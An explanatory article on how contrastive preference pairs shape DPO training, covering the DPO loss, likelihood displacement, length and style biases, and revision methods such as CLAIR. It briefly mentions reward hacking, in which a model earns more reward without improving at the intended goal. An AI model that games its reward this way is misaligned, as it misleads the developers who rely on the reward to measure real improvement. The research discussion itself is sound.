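# Contrastive preference pairs in language model alignment: why they help, how they are built, and how they change DPO training

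## What a preference pair teaches a model

Preference pairs are training data for language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Each pair contains a prompt (the text a user types) and two responses to it. The response that a person or another AI system judged better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Developers use these pairs late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to shift its habits, for instance towards correct answers or away from padding.

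Researchers disagree about what makes a preference pair useful. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that preference data gives "a better learning signal when the underlying responses are contrastive". Other groups have made similar-sounding claims but use "contrastive" to mean something else. Distinguishing these claims requires some knowledge of how training uses a pair.

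### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the likelihood of that response given the prompt. This number is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers use its logarithm. The log-likelihood is negative and rises towards zero as the response becomes more probable.

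Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses. A developer collects these and minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that response. Each training step makes the given responses more likely. SFT usually comes first in the sequence, but its data contain no examples of what to avoid. Good demonstrations are also expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

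To learn from such judgments, a training method needs an assumption that connects "this one is better" to a number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a general treatment of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

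Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Adding a hundred points to both rewards doesn't change the result, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

Before 2023, the standard way to apply this assumption to language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate reward model on the human judgments. They then used it to score new responses from the language model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version. Rafailov and colleagues call this procedure complex and often unstable, since it requires training several models and sampling from one of them throughout. The textbook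 *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train, and that a poor one can seriously harm the model that learns from it.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave the reward model out. Their starting point is a known result about the RLHF objective: for any reward function $r$, the model that best trades off reward against drift is

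$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the output of SFT. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against the model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can afford to compute. Now solve for the reward:

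$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is identical for both responses, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing except the likelihoods of the two responses under two language models, and these are easy to compute. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins, average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

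$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l)\big]$$

The subscripts stand for winning and losing, so $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood since training began, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Multiplying each change by $\beta$ gives that response's implicit reward. Both rewards start at zero because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

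The DPO loss multiplies each response's change in log-likelihood by $\beta$ to get its reward. If the chosen response has gained 8 more in log-likelihood than the rejected one, the reward margin is 0.8 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 4 at $\beta = 0.5$. A margin of 4 leaves almost no loss to reduce, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and steps the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

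$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The last bracket contains a push up on the chosen response and a push down on the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at the start, shrinks to 0.31 once the margin reaches 0.8, and approaches 1 for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, so these get the most correction. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

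The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries to the PPO ones in 58% of comparisons. DPO probably spread more because it saves work than because of this modest edge on small models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and steadier to train. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), by Pan, Cai and colleagues, lists it beside RLHF as one of the two leading ways to align a model with human preferences.

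### What the loss leaves open

For one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is zero before training, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Three hypothetical training runs change the log-likelihoods of the two responses as follows.

| Change for chosen | Change for rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.37 |
| +10 | +2 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.37 |
| −2 | −10 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.37 |

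These runs have the same loss but produce very different models. The top run makes the chosen response about 55 times more likely than before, and the bottom run makes it about seven times less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' changes in log-probability, so either response can become more or less likely.

The freedom comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, where adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the preference probability. In theory, that amount is fixed because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. But a dataset usually contains only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt, and the others can absorb any probability the pair loses. Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient as raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck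 and colleagues object that this is only one of three possible outcomes; the lower rows of the table show the other two. Both updates act on the same parameters, so one can outweigh the other. A fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement.

Whether a fall in the chosen response's likelihood is bad depends on the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset whose chosen responses score about 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones score about 6. A model whose own responses already score 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely. The pair records which response is better, but not whether either is better than what the model would have written. For this reason, some later losses specify whether each response's likelihood should rise or fall.

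The source of the responses therefore matters. A response is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, such as a different model or a human writer. The original recipe for DPO samples both responses from the reference model and has people label them. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged from the start that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses mostly come from other models. The distinction is also slightly imprecise, because researchers often still call a model's earlier samples on-policy after training has gradually changed what it produces.

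### Three properties that share a name

Authors often call DPO and related objectives contrastive because their losses compare two responses. In this sense, the term applies to every preference pair. When someone says the data should be contrastive, they may mean any of three properties.

In a minimally contrastive pair, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mean it, the responses differ in little except what makes one better. For example, if the prompt asks how many moons Mars has, the chosen response might be "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos", and the rejected one the same sentence with "three" in place of "two". If the chosen response also opened with a greeting and put the moons in a bulleted list, the model could lower its loss by learning to greet people and write lists.

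The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, according to a judge or a reward model. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, a chosen response that explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red might score 9 out of 10, while a rejected response that reads "It reflects the sea" might score 1. The gap of 8 points is wide, and the two responses share almost no words. Pan and colleagues discuss contrastiveness in this sense. They also list earlier papers that disagree about it, with two favouring larger gaps and two favouring moderate ones.

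Likelihood under the trained model is how probable each response was before preference training started. For example, a chatty model asked for a one-word synonym for "happy" might answer, "Sure! A great synonym for 'happy' is 'joyful'", with a log-likelihood of, say, −3. This becomes the rejected response. An editor supplies the chosen one, "Glad", which the model would almost never write by itself and which has a log-likelihood of −12. With the changes in the top row of the table, the chosen response rises to −8 and the rejected one falls to −7. The loss has dropped to 0.37, but the model is still more likely to give its old answer, because implicit rewards depend only on how much each log-likelihood has changed since training started.

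D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw this happen in a dataset where a stronger model had lightly revised answers from the model being trained. The rejected responses therefore started with high likelihoods and the chosen ones with low likelihoods. After training, the margins were positive, but the rejected responses were still more likely than the chosen ones. In their other datasets, both responses started with high likelihoods if the trained model had written them and low likelihoods if other models had.

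These properties are only partly independent. The two answers about Mars are almost identical on the surface, but the quality gap between them could still be large, since a wrong number ruins a factual answer. Raising the answer to the sky question from 1 out of 10 to 9, however, means writing a new one, which changes the length, tone and layout too. An experiment that widens the quality gap will therefore tend to weaken the minimal contrast, and either change could cause a gain or loss in the final model. Researchers who recommend "more contrastive" pairs often use the term for different properties, so their results can seem to conflict without contradicting each other.

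### How the experiments keep score

The discussion below uses two automatic benchmarks for chat models. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduced MixEval-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with known answers, taken from existing tests and matched to the kinds of things people ask on the web. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own responses to 805 instructions with those of the model being tested. The benchmark estimates how often the tested model would win if both models' responses were the same length.

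MixEval-Hard and AlpacaEval rank models much as people do on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 respectively. Because those correlations come from comparing models of widely different ability, they are weaker evidence that either benchmark can detect the smaller changes that preference training makes to a single model.

MixEval-Hard tests whether models answer short, mostly English questions correctly, so it can miss tone, clarity and other qualities a reader would notice in a long reply. Ni and colleagues also found that the scores of chat models correlate at 0.95 with those of the same models before any chat training. They take this as a sign that people mostly value what a model learned in pre-training, but it could equally mean that the benchmark is not very sensitive to the later stages of training, which are the ones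 at issue here. With only a thousand questions, a score near 45% also has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

AlpacaEval scores depend too much on style. On the original version, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that separates the effects of length and model, then set the length term to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected score is still used, for example in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, but length instructions alone can still change it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected score from 23% to 29% this way. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add that if a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression has no equal-length responses to fit, so its estimate is a guess.

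The correction also leaves the judge's other biases in place, such as a bias toward lists, and there are no correct answers to check the judge against. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges' preferences with concrete tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. It found no correlation between the two, and found that the judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy.

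## Why fewer differences give a clearer signal

A preference label records which of two responses is better, but not why. In the earlier example about the moons of Mars, the dataset would not show whether the label was based on the correct number, the greeting or the bulleted list.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, because training spreads the credit for a preference over every difference between the two responses, including those that had nothing to do with the preference. Their example is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where a pair is two replies to the same Reddit post and may have little in common beyond the topic. In *Addressing Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, D'Oosterlinck connects the problem with reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at what the developer wanted, and proposes minimal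 contrast as the remedy.

### What a single pair teaches

A simplified model of DPO by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, makes the argument easy to check. It describes each response by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$. Training adjusts one weight per feature, and a positive weight makes responses with more of that feature more likely. All the weights $v$ start at zero. If $\delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ is the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, the reward margin is $\beta v^\top \delta$, and each training step with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to

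$$v + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta v^\top \delta)\,\delta\big]$$

For a single pair, the update points exactly along $\delta$, regardless of which entries the annotator cared about. The factor $\sigma(-\beta v^\top \delta)$ is the DPO weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. This model is simpler than a real network but approximates one early in training, before the network's parameters have moved far.

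Suppose we score responses on correctness, length and amount of formatting. Two unrelated responses might differ by (1, 3, −2), meaning that the chosen one is somewhat more correct, much longer and less formatted. If an editor instead makes the chosen response by lightly revising the rejected one, the difference might be (1, 0.2, 0). The cosine of the angle between the update and the correctness axis measures how closely the update targets correctness. It is 1 if the update only increases correctness and 0 if the update doesn't change correctness.

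| | Unrelated responses | Revised pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in correctness, length, format | (1, 3, −2) | (1, 0.2, 0) |
| Cosine with correctness | 1/√14 = 0.27 | 1/√1.04 = 0.98 |
| Share of the margin that comes from correctness | 7% | 96% |

Suppose both trained models score a correct answer and a wrong one that is one unit longer. The model with weights proportional to (1, 3, −2) gives the correct answer 1 for being correct and the wrong answer 3 for its length, so it favours the wrong answer. The model trained on the revised pair gives them 1 and 0.2, so it favours the correct answer.

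A pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its margin grows, which makes the problem worse. Length and formatting supply 93% of the margin in the unrelated pair, so the loss is already low before the model has learned much about correctness. When both pairs reach the same margin, a model trained on the revised pair has put about 13 times as much weight on correctness as one trained on the unrelated pair.

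These figures depend on the units. If one unit of length covered three times as many words, the unrelated pair would differ by (1, 1, −2) and its cosine would rise to 0.41. In a real network, each feature's scale depends on how strongly the feature changes the log-likelihood, which developers don't choose directly.

### What more data can fix

Irrelevant differences may cancel across the thousands of pairs in a dataset. Suppose the chosen response is always one unit more correct, but is as likely to be three units shorter as three units longer, and as likely to have two units more formatting as two units less. Averaging over $N$ pairs shrinks the irrelevant part of the first update, so the update's cosine with correctness is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + 13/N}$. With 100 pairs the cosine is 0.94, and matching the 0.98 from one revised pair takes about 325. In this example, minimal contrast saves data,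 but a developer with enough unrelated pairs could reach the same cosine.

If the chosen response is one unit longer on average, however, the mean difference settles at (1, 1, 0), and the cosine stays near 0.71 no matter how many pairs the developer collects. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this case for models much like the one above and found two ways DPO learns an irrelevant feature. The first is through a mean difference in that feature, as here. The second, which they call leakage, can occur even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average. If chosen responses tend to be longer when they are much better and shorter when they are only slightly better, length carries information about the size of the quality difference, and training gives it some weight.

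Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, stress that both channels remain even with faultless labels and unlimited data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds that cancelling the mean difference leaves the leakage in place, so balancing lengths across a dataset isn't enough. Minimally contrastive pairs close both channels because the irrelevant difference within each pair is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to produce a mean difference or to correlate with quality.

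Systematic differences are likely whenever one source supplies the chosen responses and another supplies the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this for features that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones, someone who looks at nothing else can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

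$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If lists appear in 90% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, picking the response with a list, and guessing when both or neither has one, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. Drawing responses from many models weakens this pattern, because the model that uses lists most no longer always supplies the chosen response. A feature can do harm even if it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses overall. For example, if chosen responses have more headings than rejected ones in mathematics but fewer in coding, a model can learn a separate rule for each subject.

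### Length bias

Length is the easiest of these differences to measure. Curci and colleagues began with a preference dataset for the small language model OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. The chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, by a median of 64 characters. They then regenerated the responses with two models, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. With two Gemma 2 models, it was longer in 87% of pairs, by a median of 723 characters.

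In two pairings of OLMo 2 models, the chosen response was longer in only 48% and 44% of pairs, but the responses could still be told apart by style. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only style features, such as bold type and hash marks, separated the responses with an AUROC of 0.83 for one OLMo 2 pairing and 1 for another pairing, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

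Human annotators also tend to prefer longer responses. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won about 73% of the time. They trained two models on these judgments with DPO, using three random seeds each. On 300 new prompts, the average answer grew from 289 tokens to 385 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and from 310 to 378 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit rewards also matched annotators' choices on unseen pairs more often when the lengths differed clearly than when they didn't, by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 10 for Llama.

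Some of that extra length may have been useful, since longer answers are sometimes better. To study a feature that was certainly irrelevant, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to an existing dataset, using first names that signal a gender and an ethnicity. They simulated sixty annotators with a known average bias towards certain names. DPO raised the probability that the smaller model gave to the favoured gender's names from 0.50 to 0.96. For ethnicity, a third of the annotators leaned the other way, so the votes partly cancelled, but DPO still raised the corresponding probability from 0.52 to 0.99.

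The strength of a bias in the labels doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour will change. MultiPref's annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO raised the smaller model's rate of Markdown use by only 0.035, which is within the variation between random seeds.

Length has a more complicated relation to quality than a signature does. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites work that splits the appeal of long responses into desirability and information density, and warns that corrections for length often overshoot. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer, but that preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone can't distinguish a feature that makes responses better from one that every annotator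 is equally biased towards, because both would produce the same votes.

### Correcting the loss or changing the pairs

Some researchers change the loss instead of the data. R-DPO, for example, adds a length penalty. In the MultiPref experiment, a mild setting removed 77% of the smaller model's added tokens, but the implicit reward then leaned towards shorter responses. At R-DPO's published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, while the use of Markdown, another irrelevant feature, rose to a rate of 0.70, from 0.58 before preference training. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which repeated DPO over several rounds, R-DPO shortened responses by only 6%, and a simpler length penalty by 1%.

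Such corrections apply to a feature that someone has already identified. A minimally contrastive pair keeps many features the same, including ones nobody has thought of, which helps when the irrelevant differences are hard to list.

Adding ties is the opposite approach. A tie pairs two equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features. Marking each response as the winner half the time stops those features from predicting the label. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a choice between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined which hotel was better, while seven other details, such as the building's age, only correlated with quality, positively in training and negatively in the test. Accuracy reached 92% with 500 ties chosen for how strongly the model wrongly preferred one side, compared with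 75% with 500 ties picked at random. The task is artificial, and the method needs a way to change irrelevant features without affecting quality, which is hard for ordinary prose.

### What the reviser adds

The main objection to revised pairs is that the reviser introduces systematic differences of its own. In the CLAIR method, the same strong model writes every chosen response. If it tends to add a closing flourish, that flourish recurs on the chosen side, and more data won't average it out. In the example D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give, the reviser corrects a miscount of restaurants but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

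Revising the rejected response to produce the chosen one limits irrelevant differences, because most of the text is copied. Suppose again that 40% of the rejected responses contain lists. A strong model writing from scratch might use lists 90% of the time, which gives the 75% accuracy above. A reviser that keeps every existing list and adds one to a tenth of the remaining drafts brings the share to 46%, and the accuracy falls to 53%. But a light revision may also make little relevant improvement. If it improves correctness by only 0.1 and adds 0.2 of length, the cosine in the toy example drops from 0.98 to 0.45. A smaller edit gives a clearer signal only if it reduces the irrelevant change proportionally more than the relevant one.

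The available evidence is again about length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed a response's length too much. Even so, DPO on their revised pairs made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 when the pairs came from a judge choosing between two of the model's own answers. On the same revised pairs, a paired version of KTO, another preference loss, added only 160 characters, so the data can't be the whole explanation. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) attributes DPO's long outputs mainly to the link between length and preference in the data, but cites studies that attribute them partly to DPO's own optimisation.

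D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that developers could instruct the reviser not to make responses longer, but developers would again have to name the feature in advance. A style-only classifier like the one Curci and colleagues used could help find features that developers didn't name. If the classifier can identify the revised responses without using their content, the model can learn the same shortcut.

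## How contrasted responses are made

CLAIR, the method behind the revised pairs of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, stands for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. The model in training, $M$, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model, the reviser, edits that answer lightly, and the edited version becomes the chosen response:

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

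Nobody compares the two responses afterwards. The label rests on the assumption that the stronger model's edits are improvements.

### The CLAIR procedure

In the original experiments, the model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4 Turbo. The 32,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset that covers many subjects.

In the revision prompt, GPT-4 Turbo plays a teacher improving a student's answer. The teacher must make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with minimal changes, copying every part that needs no correction. The revised answer must not hint that it is a revision, presumably because such hints would distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The teacher first reasons step by step about what to improve, then writes out the whole corrected answer.

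D'Oosterlinck and colleagues threw out replies that broke the required format and revisions that greatly changed the length, which mostly came from GPT-4 Turbo misunderstanding the task. About 29,000 pairs remained.

One revision is printed in full. A user supplies a table of five restaurants, three in Paris, one in New York and one in London, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to "the given context". Llama's answer counts 2 of the 5 restaurants as being in Paris under the heading "Specificity", but 3 of the 5 under "Frequency". It concludes that the example is highly relevant, then asks the user how they would rate it.

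GPT-4 Turbo's revision changes the 2 to a 3, which removes the contradiction, and drops the odd closing question. Its other changes are mostly padding. It adds that three out of five is 60%, states under both headings that Paris is prominent in the table, mentions the city's fame for food, and ends by restating the verdict. The answer grows from about 140 to about 170 words. The request for a "more engaging" answer may well have caused the padding.

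The revision also leaves some of the answer's weaknesses unfixed. The text under "Specificity" is still a count of restaurants, and now that the count is right, it repeats the point under the other heading. The user asked for an evaluation using an Excel table, but neither version offers one or points out that the user never said what the context was.

A reviser can also make an answer worse. Argilla's *CLAIR*, a documentation page for software that implements the method, includes a revision by the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The question is how many gaps there are between the Earth and the Moon. The student answers that there are none and gives the average distance as about 384,400 kilometres. The reviser describes this answer as clear and concise in its reasoning but edits it anyway. The new version denies that there are any "empty spaces" or any "significant separation" between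 the two bodies, which contradicts the distance it still gives. The CLAIR method would label this version as the chosen response.

Checks on format and length wouldn't catch that pair. Argilla's tutorial, *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)*, runs the same reviser on ten answers from the released CLAIR dataset and also has no step that compares the revision with the original. A developer could add a judge to compare them, but this would require another call to a strong model for every pair.

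### Three constructions for comparison

CLAIR's chosen responses differ from ordinary ones because a stronger model wrote them and because they stay close to the rejected response. To separate the effect of each difference, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three more datasets from the same prompts.

For the on-policy judge dataset, Llama answers each prompt twice and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer. The judge uses the same criteria as the reviser: clarity, correctness and engagement. This method requires a second sample from a small model, but the judge writes only some reasoning and a number, whereas a reviser writes an entire answer. However, the judge can only choose between Llama's two answers. If both put 2 of the 5 restaurants in Paris, the pair contains no example of the correct count.

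The off-policy judge dataset reuses responses written by other models, along with their existing UltraFeedback scores. It takes the least work to build because it requires no new text. But around 80% of its chosen responses came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, so the "better" response is often worse than what Llama would have written.

In the Stronger Preferred dataset, as in CLAIR, Llama writes the rejected response and a stronger model writes the preferred one, but the stronger model answers the prompt from scratch instead of revising Llama's answer. DPO training on these pairs lowered Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, which suggests that having a better writer is not all that matters.

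### How alike the responses are

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the overlap between the two responses in each pair in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either. Levenshtein edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other.

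| Dataset | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | 39.1 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | 18.1 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.4 | 1,607 |

They conclude that CLAIR gives the best contrasts "by a wide margin". That is fair for Stronger Preferred, where the edit distance is 45% greater than in CLAIR, but not for the on-policy judge, where CLAIR's edit distance is only 12% lower. The Jaccard similarities are also close, at 43.1% for CLAIR and 39.1% for the on-policy judge. If both responses in a pair had 100 distinct tokens, they would share about 60 of them in CLAIR and about 56 with the on-policy judge. Two answers that Llama writes independently are nearly as similar as an answer and its revision, presumably because one model tends to reuse the same layout and phrases.

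The revisions are also fairly extensive. Their average edit distance is 1,108 characters, which is more than the length of Llama's whole answer about the restaurants.

Neither measure is precise. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, and any two English texts share common words. Edit distance tends to grow with length, which may be why the off-policy pairs have a lower edit distance than the on-policy ones despite sharing far fewer tokens. More importantly, neither measure distinguishes a corrected number from a remark about Parisian food. Revised pairs and judged on-policy pairs differ by similar amounts, so if models learn more from revised pairs, the reason is probably what the differences are about.

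*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports this reading. The researchers gave a model the opening of a chosen response, had it continue, and used the result as the rejected response. The two responses begin with identical text, but nothing ensures that their remaining differences are about quality. DPO on these pairs did slightly worse than DPO on ordinary pairs, scoring 60.9% against 61.3% on question answering and 15.2% against 16.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

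### Other ways to revise

Jiang and colleagues give the reviser both responses from an existing preference pair, whereas the reviser in CLAIR has to improve a response without seeing a better one. Their reviser, GPT-4, makes the fewest changes that bring the rejected response up to the standard of the chosen one, and the result replaces the old chosen response. On question answering and mathematics, where the old chosen response was the known correct solution, the reviser could also reply "None" if the rejected response was already good enough. This removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs.

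With the ordinary DPO loss, the revised pairs raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.0% to 20.6%. The model's responses were about a quarter shorter than after DPO on the original pairs, but still a third longer than before preference training. By contrast, responses grew much longer after DPO on CLAIR pairs, but the two experiments started from different models and used different baselines.

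The revisions for 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs cost an estimated $876, or 1.4 cents each. At that rate, 32,000 revisions would cost about $460, and CLAIR's step-by-step reasoning would raise the cost. With Jiang and colleagues' modified loss, revisions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a downloadable model, led to a score of 21.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as the 22.4% with GPT-4's revisions.

A model can also revise its own answers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, use two copies of the same model, an actor that answers and a refiner that judges and corrects. Their prompts contain several requirements at once, such as a story that must end with a given sentence. The procedure runs as follows:

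1. The actor writes several responses to a prompt, and the refiner judges each one several times and takes a majority vote.
2. The refiner writes several corrections of a failed response and judges those too.
3. If none passes, the refiner corrects the corrections, and the search branches out until one passes.
4. The original failure becomes the rejected response and the successful correction becomes the chosen one. The intermediate attempts drop out of the pair.

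The search takes many more model calls than a single revision, but it needs a stronger model only at the start, to teach the actor and refiner their roles. Similarity was 0.90 within pairs and 0.85 between independent samples, another small difference.

Cheng and colleagues also tested directly whether irrelevant differences between responses do harm. In one task, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected response was always a wrong count in lower case. When the chosen response was a correct count in capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals, but its counting improved less than when both responses were in lower case. In another task, the model had to begin and end a story with given sentences. Training on pairs that told the same story improved its accuracy, while training on pairs that told two different stories made it less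 accurate than before. These tasks exaggerate the problem, since every pair in the counting task had the same irrelevant difference. Leaving the refined pairs out of the full method lowered the score by 2.6 points on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

If the refiner wrongly accepts one of its own corrections, a response that still breaks the instruction enters the data as the chosen response. After three rounds of training, the refiner accepted 90.5% of its own corrections on a test set, but GPT-4o accepted only 79.0%.

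Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces a general request for improvement with written principles. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe the principles as guiding a model to revise answers to make them safer. The original method used the revisions for supervised fine-tuning and got its preference pairs from an AI judge, but a developer who keeps the drafts can pair each one with its revision. The principles define how the two should differ. They do less to keep everything else the same, because the safe version of a harmful answer may be a refusal that shares almost no text with it.

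For the Llama 3.1 models, Meta's human annotators compared two responses and could then improve the one they preferred by editing it, which produced a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the aim was a larger quality gap rather than minimal contrast. The edited and rejected responses come from separate drafts, so they are likely to differ in many ways, but the ranking also contains a pair much like CLAIR's, the edited response and the chosen one it revises. People can check facts that a reviser model would get wrong, but their time costs far more than 1.4 cents a response.

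Later methods differ in what they revise. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025), a model compares several lines of reasoning that reach the known answer, lists the decisive points they share, and rewrites them as one compact explanation. The rewrite is the chosen response and the raw reasoning is the rejected one. Both reach the right answer, so the pair teaches a way of explaining rather than correctness. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) revises the prompt instead of the responses. If either of two sampled responses scores below a threshold, a model rewrites the instruction and the model being trained answers again, up to a set number of times. This removes failures caused by unclear instructions, but the responses in each pair are still independent samples.

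### Corrupting a good response

Editing can also turn a good response into a deliberately bad one. This works well in mathematics, because changing almost any number or symbol in a correct solution makes it wrong.

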